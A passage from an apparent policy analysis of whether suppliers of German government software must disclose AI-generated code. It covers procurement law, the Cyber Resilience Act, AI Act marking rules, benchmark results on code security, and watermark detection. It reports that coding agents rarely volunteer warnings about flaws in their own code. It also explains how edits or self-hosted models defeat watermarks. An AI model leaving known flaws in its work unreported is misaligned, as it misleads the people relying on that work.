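The supplier must also deliver the program free of malware and check it with an up-to-date scanner shortly before delivery. Scanners mainly recognise known malware, so they are of little use against an accidental flaw, such as a page that lets any user open other people's files. The terms for ready-made software also prohibit hidden functions that copy or manipulate the authority's data, but this ban does not normally cover accidental flaws either.

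AI makes the most difference under the rules on rights. With custom software, the authority normally receives the source code and a permanent right to use and change the program. This right is exclusive only if the contract makes it so. German copyright law protects a program only if it is a person's own intellectual creation, so code that a model wrote with little human guidance probably has no copyright. The authority can still use such code, because nobody has a right to forbid that. But a supplier that has promised exclusive rights cannot deliver them for this code, since a competitor who obtained a copy could reuse it. A careful supplier therefore has a reason to mention the AI before signing.

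A model can also reproduce code from its training data. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a program to provide its source code under the same licence. If a supplier delivers copied code without meeting the licence conditions, the authority has not received the rights it paid for. The supplier has to fix this, for instance by replacing the copied lines, even if it did not know that they were copied.

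The supplier normally has to repair defects free of charge for two years after acceptance. It cannot refuse on the grounds that an AI model caused the defect. Compensation is harder to get, because it depends on fault and EVB-IT limits it in cases of ordinary negligence. German law presumes that the supplier was at fault unless it proves otherwise, which would be difficult if it had delivered thousands of lines of code that nobody had read.

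Documentation explains how to install, use and maintain the finished program. It does not have to describe how the programmers worked. An authority may learn by accident that they used an AI coding assistant, because some assistants add their name to their changes in the version history, the record of every change to the code. A supplier can switch off this labelling or deliver the source code without the history.

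When a project's requirements change every few weeks, authorities often use the services form instead of the creation contract and pay for programmers' time. The 2018 version of this form, *Vertrag über IT-Dienstleistungen*, is older than today's coding assistants, although a copy from a tender for cybersecurity advice shows a last change in January 2025. Under a services contract, the supplier owes competent work but no particular result. If the program turns out badly, the authority has to show that the work itself was poor and that the supplier was responsible. How the programmers used AI could then be important evidence. AI use also affects the price, because a supplier that bills by the hour may charge only for hours that people actually worked, not a full day for a task that a model finished in ten minutes.

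### When a supplier has to mention AI anyway

A supplier may need the authority's consent to use an AI model even if the resulting code needs no label. For example, if a programmer pastes confidential code from a tax office's program into an external AI service and asks it to extend the program, the AI company receives a copy of that code. The supplier has then probably broken its duty of confidentiality unless the tax office agreed.

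The rule is stricter for personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a supplier that processes such data on an authority's behalf needs the authority's authorisation before it involves another company in the processing. A supplier that wants to test its program by sending real taxpayers' records to an AI service therefore has to name the service. It can avoid this by using invented records or running a model on its own computers. Neither rule shows which lines of code the model wrote.

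An authority can also ask a supplier about its tools. The supplier normally has no duty to volunteer these details, but if it answers, it must do so truthfully. If it lies to win the contract, the authority may be able to rescind the contract for fraudulent misrepresentation. Putting the question in the tender documents also lets every bidder include the extra work in its price.

### ITZBund's additional clauses

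Hesse does not say what ITZBund's additional clauses for sensitive software development require or what makes a project sensitive. The clauses probably relate to AI-generated code, since the government mentioned them in an answer about it, but this does not mean they require disclosure.

Ordinary security clauses would also have been a relevant answer. A contract might require programmers to work only on isolated computers, which would prevent them from using an online assistant, though they might still use a model installed on the same machines. A right to inspect the source code would let ITZBund look for flaws without knowing who wrote it. A clause might also prohibit suppliers from sending ITZBund's code to outside services, which would restrict some uses of AI without requiring suppliers to report others.

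The government could have security reasons for keeping the wording confidential, but bidders have to see the clauses before they agree to them. Any disclosure duty would apply only to contracts that include the clauses. An authority that bought software without going through ITZBund would have to add a similar clause itself.

### Training and testing

The main legal requirement behind the training for federal employees is Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy. Since February 2025, it has required organisations that use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about them. The original version does not require a set number of training hours, an exam or a certificate. How much employees must learn depends on what they already know and how they use the system. An experienced programmer may need to learn mainly about a coding assistant's typical mistakes and which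 files must not be uploaded, while an official who has never programmed would need to learn much more.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage training. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, whose changes to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The German government still referred to legal requirements three months later, so it evidently thought some duty remained.

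*KI-Systeme und (europäische) Regulierung*, a 2026 presentation on procurement by the law firm Menold Bezler, takes a similar view. A public body that uses a standard AI product is a "deployer" under the AI Act and usually has to train its staff. The presentation adds that the body depends on the manufacturer to follow the rules and has no real way to check or influence the product. Training doesn't change that, but employees who know an assistant's weaknesses can at least examine its output.

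The same applies to a supplier's programmers. Their employer is the deployer of the assistant they use, so it is responsible for training them. It has to send the authority proof of the training only if the contract requires it.

The security checks and continuous monitoring in Hesse's summary are measures against the risks of powerful AI in general, and the government may have mentioned them only in its other answer. They apply to federal IT systems as a whole, which is an advantage because they can also find flaws in old code that people wrote.

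Different checks find different flaws. For example, a program may lack a permission check, so that any employee who changes a number in the web address can read someone else's file. An automatic code scanner may miss this flaw, because every line is valid and the scanner has no information about who should see which file. A human tester with two ordinary accounts could find it in minutes by trying to open one account's files from the other. Monitoring might later catch an employee who opens 5,000 files in an hour but would probably miss one who opens three. Hesse does not report which checks federal bodies carry out or how often.

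### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU regulation from 2024 on the security of hardware and software products. The CRA applies to most software that companies supply commercially, including programs made for a single customer, so it would cover much of what federal bodies buy. It does not cover products made exclusively for national security or defence, or those specifically designed to process classified information. Programs that an authority writes for its own use are normally outside it too, because the authority does not put them on the market.

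The duties start at different times:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, for products placed on the market from then on |

The reporting duty was already in force when the government answered in October, and it also covers older products. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to the responsible national cybersecurity team, which in Germany is at BSI. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so an authority that uses the software should hear about an exploited flaw directly from the manufacturer.

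From December 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of a product, deliver it without known exploitable flaws and fix new ones without delay. They must normally provide security updates for at least five years, compared with the usual two years of defect liability under EVB-IT. Authorities buying such products will have to consider these requirements when they choose a supplier.

Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. It must include at least the top-level components, those the program uses directly. If a serious flaw is found in a widely used component, the manufacturer can search its SBOMs to see within minutes which of its products contain that component.

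An SBOM does not show which code an AI model wrote. It might list a library for reading PDFs, with its supplier and version number, but the manufacturer's own code normally appears only as part of the product, whether employees wrote it themselves or generated it with AI. A library that a model adds belongs in the SBOM, but if the model instead copies 40 lines from that library into the manufacturer's file, the SBOM is unlikely to reveal the copying. The CRA also does not entitle buyers to the SBOM. The manufacturer keeps it with the technical documentation for the supervisory authorities and can decide whether to share it with customers.

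*Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, published by the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), discusses whether the CRA can keep pace with AI's rapid and often unpredictable code generation. The CRA's rules should adapt fairly well because they cover the product's security, not how the manufacturer made it. Whoever sells a program is responsible for all of it. The rules are harder to apply in practice, because a small company that generates a new version every day has to update its risk assessment, tests and SBOM just as often, and supervisors can examine only a few products closely.

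The CRA's rule on third-party components may also fit AI-generated code badly. It requires manufacturers to take particular care when they build in such components, but code that a model writes for a manufacturer probably counts as the manufacturer's own, even though the manufacturer may understand it no better than a downloaded library. The CRA's general duty to assess risks still covers this code.

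The CRA allows member states to set additional cybersecurity requirements when they buy products for specific purposes, provided the requirements are necessary, proportionate and compatible with other EU law. This leaves room for a German disclosure duty, so the government could hardly argue that the CRA prevents it from asking about AI-generated code in sensitive projects.

### Whether Article 50 of the AI Act covers code

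Article 50 of the AI Act contains two marking rules that could matter for code. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Users of such systems must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The government's July answer relied on that exception. The disclosure rule does not apply to program code delivered to an authority, because such code doesn't inform the public.

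It is less clear whether the rule for providers covers code. Article 50 does not expressly include or exempt program code, but code is text in the ordinary technical sense. On the other hand, the reasons given in the Act mainly concern misinformation, fraud and impersonation, and a sorting function does not mislead anyone about who is speaking. The rule also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, which might include an assistant that completes half-written lines of code.

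The Digital Omnibus left this question open. It gave providers whose systems were already on the market before August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to introduce the marking. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but those have little to do with AI-generated code, since an ordinary program does not become an AI system just because an AI model wrote it.

mobiFlip reported on 6 October that OpenAI is introducing an invisible watermark called Textgrain in the EU for suitable texts from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For Codex, the watermark may cover only the explanations and summaries it writes, and not the code itself.

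Code is hard to watermark. A common method for text makes the model slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern. A detector then checks whether those words occur more often than they would by chance. This works when there are several equally good ways to continue a sentence. In code, one wrong symbol can break the program, so there is often only one sensible continuation. Programmers can also unintentionally weaken the pattern when they rename variables or delete comments.

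Even if the rule covers code, the duty applies to the company that provides the AI system. A software supplier that only uses Codex does not have to preserve the mark or tell its customer about it. A supplier that offers an AI system under its own name can become a provider and take on the duty. ITZBund is probably the provider of KIPITZ because it developed the platform and put it into service.

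### A module of 10,000 lines

Suppose a federal agency orders a module for managing grant applications. In January 2027, the supplier delivers 10,000 lines of code, 6,000 of which were written by an AI model. The model also added an open-source library for reading PDFs. The agency did not ask about AI, the supplier did not promise exclusive rights, and no confidential or personal data went to the AI company.

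| Rules | Must the supplier report the 6,000 lines? | What the agency must receive or be told |
|---|---|---|
| Standard EVB-IT terms (creation contract) | No | The working module, its documentation and normally its source code, with the agreed rights |
| ITZBund's clauses, if the contract includes them | Depends on their wording, which the government's answer as reported does not reveal | Whatever the clauses require in addition |
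| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Since September 2026, a warning if attackers exploit a flaw in the module |
| AI Act | No | Nothing from the supplier about the code's origin |

The CRA does not require an SBOM for the module because the supplier delivers it before December 2027. If the supplier delivered it after that date, it would have to list the PDF library in an SBOM but would not have to share it with the agency. In either case, the agency can get an SBOM by requiring one in the contract.

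Suppose one of the 6,000 lines should have checked whether a user may open a file, but doesn't. An attacker finds the flaw and starts copying applications. The supplier learns of the attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027. It has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send the early warning and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send the fuller notification. It must also tell the agency about the flaw and, if necessary, how to limit the damage. The agency can demand a free repair under EVB-IT, because the module is only weeks old. The supplier does not have to disclose in any of these steps that a model wrote the faulty line.

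To find out how much of the module was AI-generated, the agency would have needed a contract clause that clearly defined the term. Suppose the supplier's programmers rewrote 1,500 of the model's 6,000 lines before delivery. The AI-generated share of the module would be 60% if the rewritten lines count and 45% if they don't.

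## Whether disclosure would make government software safer

Under a disclosure duty, the agency that ordered the 10,000-line module would learn that an AI model wrote 6,000 of the lines. The module would become safer only if the agency used this information well. For example, checking those lines more closely makes sense if AI-generated code has more flaws than other code, or different ones.

### What controlled tests found

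Early studies of the security of AI-assisted code were discouraging. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues found flaws in about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote for tasks with a known security risk. In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues found that people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people who didn't, and were more likely to think their code was secure. Models have changed so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

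In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and elsewhere published BaxBench, a test in which an AI model writes the server side of a web application. They checked whether each program worked and then attacked it with prepared exploits, which succeeded against about half of the working programs. The share of working programs with flaws could be higher, because a program that resisted every exploit may still have a flaw that none of them targeted.

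Models can learn published tasks during training, which makes an old test easier for them. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an AI model to create new applications in the style of BaxBench, along with tests and exploits. A person needs about 15 minutes to check each one, compared with three hours to build one by hand. Results on the 40 new applications followed the same trends as on BaxBench, and the hardest ones were difficult even for the best models tested.

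*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tasks closer to everyday programming. Its benchmark, SusVibes, consists of 186 features from open-source projects that average 236,000 lines of code. The study tested coding agents, which are models with tools for reading a project, editing its files and running tests. The researchers removed the code for each feature and asked the agents to write it again, giving them a description of the feature but no warning about the specific risk. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked for a particular known flaw.

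Claude 4 Sonnet produced a working feature in 57.0% of the tasks, but one that was both working and secure in only 11.8%. None of the 12 combinations of model and agent got above 13%. In one task, the agent had to write a password check for Django, a widely used toolkit for websites. Its version answered immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version deliberately takes about as long as a normal check. An attacker could measure the difference to find out which usernames exist, but an official trying out the login page would not notice it.

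Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports results from September for Endor Labs, a company that sells software security products:

| Model and agent | Feature works | Works and is secure | Share of working features with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
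| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

Progress has been uneven. According to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Codex reached 22.4% with GPT-5.5 in April, slightly more than with the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The first row is also not fully comparable with the others, because Endor Labs left out tasks with unreasonably strict security tests and did not count answers that a model had apparently memorised. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), excluding memorised answers lowers the secure share for another Anthropic model, Opus 5, from 46.4% to 32.4%.

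These figures do not show that AI models write worse code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features for which a human programmer had first written flawed code, so the people's first attempts would have scored 0% for security, compared with 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. That comparison is unfair to the programmers, because the researchers selected tasks that people had failed. The benchmark can show whether one model writes more secure code than another, and that working code from any of them still needs a security check.

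### Flaws copied from older code

Federal agencies often need to extend old programs, and an AI model reads the old code before it writes new code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model also repeats mistakes from the old code.

The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and removed the code there. They then prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. Agents had to fill the same gap from the same description in both versions, five times each.

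GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of its attempts when the neighbouring code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. Across five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average difference was 35 percentage points. In another experiment, with 96 tasks, the difference was only about 8 points. The neighbouring programs in that experiment were unrelated to the new one, and the agent could have ignored them.

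A general reminder to follow good security practice helped but did not solve the problem. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the existing code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was insecure. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style made the difference larger, and an agency might well put that ordinary instruction in a contract.

The same model produced very different flaw rates depending on the code around it, which weakens the case for a simple AI label. An agency may learn more from the condition of its old code than from knowing whether AI wrote the new part. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing flaws before giving an agent new tasks. They did not test human programmers under the same conditions, and people also copy from old code.

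When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents found the specific flaw about 70% of the time. They seldom mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw at the end of its work in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agency could therefore catch some flaws by requiring suppliers to run a separate review of all new code, which costs little and doesn't depend on labelling AI-generated code.

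### Code in real projects

Benchmarks concentrate on risky tasks, whereas real programs also contain a lot of harmless code. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned files on GitHub that carried a note crediting an AI tool. The scanner found at least one flaw of a recognised type in 12.1% of them. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) puts the number of files at 7,703 and links the 12.1% to Python, but that figure matches the share for all languages together.

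The 12% is far below the 58% in the benchmark table largely because Schreiber and Tippe counted all kinds of files. Their automatic scanner also misses many flaws, such as a forgotten permission check, and sometimes raises false alarms. The sample contains only code whose developers chose to mention AI, and they may be more careful than average. Above all, the study had no matching group of human-written files, so it cannot show whether 12% is high.

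A comparison needs human and AI code that does similar things. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matches code that a model probably wrote with human code from real projects. The two were similar in structure, and their differences in security depended on the programming language. Mistakes in identifying the AI code would obscure any real difference between the two. The study also covers only code that developers decided to keep, after any checks they made.

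*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) also reports that developers use AI mostly for tests, documentation and code that connects components, while people still write most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Flaws in test files seldom endanger anyone, so a raw comparison with human-written code could make AI-written code look safer than it is. Some types of flaw were still more common in the AI-written code, and flaws remained longer when people reviewed the code only superficially.

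Few studies have directly compared the security of human and AI-generated code, and most are small, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a study of matched human and AI code in Python, Java and C. The evidence so far supports careful review of AI-generated code but does not establish that it is generally worse than code written by suppliers' employees. The difference probably varies by language, task and model, and it may have changed since researchers collected the code for this study.

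### How much a label helps a reviewer

The best practical argument for disclosure is that reviewers don't have time to read all the code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that human review of the code from Endor Labs' test of Fable 5.1 would cost about $7,800, because a reviewer cannot tell which solutions are secure without reading them all. That is about $39 for each of the 200 tasks. Compagna puts the cost of producing the code at $672. A label that directed reviewers to the code that most needs review could save a lot of money.

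Whether disclosure would make government software safer depends on how common AI-generated code is and how much its flaw rate differs from that of other code. Suppose AI wrote 100 of an agency's 1,000 modules, and 12% of those 100 have a serious flaw, compared with 4% of the rest. The agency reviews every module labelled as AI-generated and finds every flaw in them.

There are 12 flawed modules among the 100 that AI wrote and 36 among the other 900. If the agency reviews only the labelled modules, it covers 25% of the flawed ones with a tenth of the work of reviewing all 1,000. That is 2.5 times as many flawed modules as it would cover, on average, by picking 100 at random. But the other 75% of the flawed modules have no label, so an agency that relaxed its checks on unlabelled modules could easily end up worse off.

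Now suppose AI wrote 80% of the modules, and the flaw rates are 6% for these and 5% for the others:

| | AI wrote 10% | AI wrote 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled modules | 100 | 800 |
| Flawed modules with a label | 12 | 48 |
| Flawed modules without a label | 36 | 10 |
| Share of flawed modules covered | 25% | 83% |
| Flawed modules per 100 labelled ones | 12 | 6 |
| Flawed modules per 100 random ones | 4.8 | 5.8 |
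| Review cost per flawed module, labelled | $325 | $650 |
| Review cost per flawed module, random | $813 | $672 |

The agency has to review 80% of its software to cover 83% of the flawed modules. Knowing that a module is labelled raises the chance that it is flawed only from 5.8% to 6%.

More generally, suppose AI writes a share *p* of the modules, and that these have flaw rate *a* while the others have flaw rate *b*. A module labelled as AI-written is then *a*/(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) times as likely to be flawed as a random one, and this ratio is at most 1/*p*. If AI writes 80% of the modules, reviewing labelled ones finds on average at most 1.25 times as many flawed modules as reviewing the same number chosen at random, even if the human-written modules have no flaws.

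Choosing which modules to review by what they do would often work better than choosing them by label. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 modules in the second case check logins and permissions, and 20 of those are flawed. Reviewing those 100 would cover 34% of all flawed modules with a tenth of the work of reviewing every module. A hundred labelled modules chosen at random would include only six flawed ones. The agency can pick modules by function from its own design documents, without asking who or what wrote the code.

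Incomplete labelling reduces the benefit further. If suppliers in the first case label only half of the AI-written modules, and the labelled ones are typical of the rest, the agency covers six of the 48 flawed modules instead of 12.

### Tracing, licences and responsibility

A record of AI use could still be useful after someone discovers a problem. Suppose BSI finds that one version of a model regularly writes file-upload code that doesn't check file names, so an attacker can overwrite other files. An agency that had recorded which model version was used for each module could find the modules to check within minutes, much as a manufacturer uses a software bill of materials to find a faulty component.

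There is some evidence that AI models repeat flaws in this way. *AI Code in the Wild* describes almost identical insecure passages in unrelated projects and attributes them to shared models. But different models also produce the same types of flaw. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave identical requests for automation scripts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Of the 17 types of flaw found, nine appeared in code from all three and another five in code from two. An agency that searched only the modules from one model would probably miss many similar flaws in the rest.

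If the insecure passages are nearly identical, the agency can also search for them in all of its software, which would find even the copies that people made by hand. The record is most useful when the same mistake takes many different forms. The agency would then need the model's name and version, because the label "AI-generated" would be too vague.

Disclosure has a clearer benefit for rights in the code. A security test cannot show whether a person wrote enough of a program for copyright to exist, so an agency that needs exclusive rights has to ask how the code was written. The risk that a model has copied open-source code is a weaker reason for disclosure, because a tool that compares the whole program with published code can find such copies whether a person or a model put them there. Labelling the AI-generated parts could still help a lawyer decide where to look first.

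Supporters of disclosure also expect it to make suppliers more accountable. A label could matter in a dispute over compensation, though it would not change the supplier's duty to repair defects. The agency's claim would be stronger if the record showed 6,000 generated lines that nobody had read, and weaker if it showed that an experienced programmer had read and tested the code.

Knowing whether code has been reviewed is probably more useful in general than knowing who or what wrote it. An agency can do more if it is told that nobody has checked the permission system than if it is told that AI wrote 60% of it.

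### The objections

The strongest objection is that a general label may soon apply to almost everything. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. Google says agents write 75% of its new code. If German suppliers reach similar levels, the agency in the example will be in the second case, where the label barely matters.

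Supporters can reply that the share of AI-written code varies within a program. If people still write most of the security-critical parts, as *AI Code in the Wild* found, a label on an AI-written login system would remain unusual and informative. This argument will weaken as agents write more of those parts. Disclosure rules could instead require suppliers to identify any code that no person has reviewed, which could remain useful even if AI wrote everything.

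Defining what a supplier would have to disclose is also hard. A programmer might ask a model for a design and type the code by hand, or write a function and have a model rewrite it for speed. Counting lines, as in the example with 60% and 45%, works poorly in both cases. Careful suppliers would label everything if the definition were broad, but a narrow definition would let suppliers avoid labeling anything by making a few small edits.

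Disclosure could also hurt honest suppliers. If agencies regard AI-generated code as inferior, a supplier that discloses it may lose to a competitor that conceals it, and the agency could seldom prove the concealment. Many other statements in a tender, such as those about staff experience, are also hard to verify, but public buyers still ask for them because false answers have legal consequences. It would help if agencies worded the question neutrally and promised not to mark bids down for using AI.

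Finally, critics say that the state should test the software instead of asking about its origin, since a missing permission check is equally dangerous whether a person or a model left it out. That is correct, and models that find flaws in existing software should make such testing cheaper. But information about origin is still useful, because testers have limited time and need to decide where to start.

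Automatic repair is also less advanced than the argument suggests. *SecProbe* (2026) measures how well coding agents find and fix flaws in 353 tasks. The best combination of agent and model, which used GLM-5.3, passed 28% of its runs under strict scoring. Agents often fixed part of the problem, and average scores for the combinations ranged from 51 to 76. But partly repaired software may still be open to attack, so for now agencies will need people to check the repairs in sensitive systems.

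If an agency can't afford both testing and disclosure, testing is the better investment. But disclosure costs much less if it consists of a few questions in the tender documents, and the answers could make some of the testing more efficient. Requiring every line of code to be labelled would be expensive and would probably add little.

### Whether a machine could find the AI-generated code

If software could recognise AI-generated code reliably, the agency would not have to trust the supplier. The two main approaches are to judge finished code by its style and to have the model leave a hidden mark in the code as it writes.

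Coding style is poor evidence in a contract dispute over whether code was AI-generated. The matched study of real projects found that AI-generated code had more comments than human code and that other files reused it less, but the two were similar in structure. A supplier could delete the comments in seconds, and a careful employee who writes many comments might have trouble proving the work was their own.

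Press reports differ on whether OpenAI's new hidden watermark for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU covers program code. Bonk's (2026) headline, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, includes code, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, mentions only text. The European Commission's guidelines reportedly exclude source code from the AI Act's marking rule, so OpenAI may not have to mark it.

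On psychology texts, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those with 400 tokens. OpenAI had set it to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where word choice is more limited. After someone changed a quarter of the words, the detection rate fell to 17%. Rijo gives no rate for code, but word choice is also more limited there.

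A simplified calculation shows why a watermark is harder to detect when the model has fewer real choices of token. Suppose the watermark's secret pattern favours half of all tokens. In an unmarked passage of 200 tokens, about 100 come from the favoured half, and chance typically moves this number up or down by about seven. If the model raises the share to 65%, the detector counts about 130, far too many to be chance. But if the programming language dictates 160 of the tokens and the model has a real choice at only 40, the expected count is 106, which the detector cannot distinguish from ordinary variation. A longer file helps because the surplus grows faster than the variation, although programmers may well edit a long file more.

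In the first case above, AI wrote 100 of 1,000 modules. If OpenAI's rates applied, at 80% detection the agency would correctly identify 80 of those modules and wrongly suspect nine human-written ones. At 17%, it would identify 17, miss 83 and still wrongly suspect nine, so about a third of its accusations would be false. Real rates for code could be better or worse than either figure.

An agency could not run this check today, because OpenAI gives access to the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

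Anthropic's text watermark also runs in Claude Code, according to InfoQ (2026). It does not record the customer's identity or request, which protects privacy but limits its value as evidence. Anthropic also attaches signed information about origin to the files that Claude generates, according to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. A programmer who copies the code into another file leaves this information behind.

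Even if a detector worked perfectly on every commercial model, suppliers could run openly available models on their own computers and switch the watermark off. A missing watermark would therefore never prove that a person wrote the code. Watermarks might occasionally expose a false statement, but a disclosure duty would have to rely mainly on records that suppliers keep while they work.

### Rules elsewhere

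The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, has a disclosure rule written specifically for code, part of the formal policy on AI-assisted contributions that Sun and colleagues mention. A contributor who uses an AI tool should name the tool and the model version in a line attached to the change. A person must still sign for the contribution and take responsibility for it, which an AI agent may not do. Contributors don't have to report what percentage of the code or which lines the AI wrote, and the disclosure stays with the code in the version history. The rule depends on contributors' honesty, as a German disclosure duty would.

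Government purchasing rules mostly deal with AI in more general terms:

- **Australia:** The government's model clauses cover suppliers that use AI while delivering a service as well as the purchase of AI systems. An authority could apply the terms on services to programmers who use a coding assistant, but the clauses are not specifically about code.
- **United States:** A White House memorandum from April 2025 asks federal agencies to consider whether a tender should require suppliers to disclose their use of AI in carrying out the contract. This is broad enough to include programming, but the agency decides whether to ask.
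- **United Kingdom:** Official guidance offers authorities optional questions for bidders, including whether AI forms part of the product or service. A bidder might reasonably answer no for an ordinary program that a model helped to write.
- **European Union:** The model clauses for public buyers are for purchases of AI systems. They would not normally apply to a grant management module just because AI wrote some of it.

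Germany would therefore not be unusual in having no general duty to label AI-generated code. The Australian and American approaches suggest a modest alternative, which is to ask about AI in contracts where the answer would affect what the authority does next. For a sensitive system, the authority could ask which models the supplier uses, whether confidential code leaves the supplier's computers, and who has reviewed the code that controls access to data.
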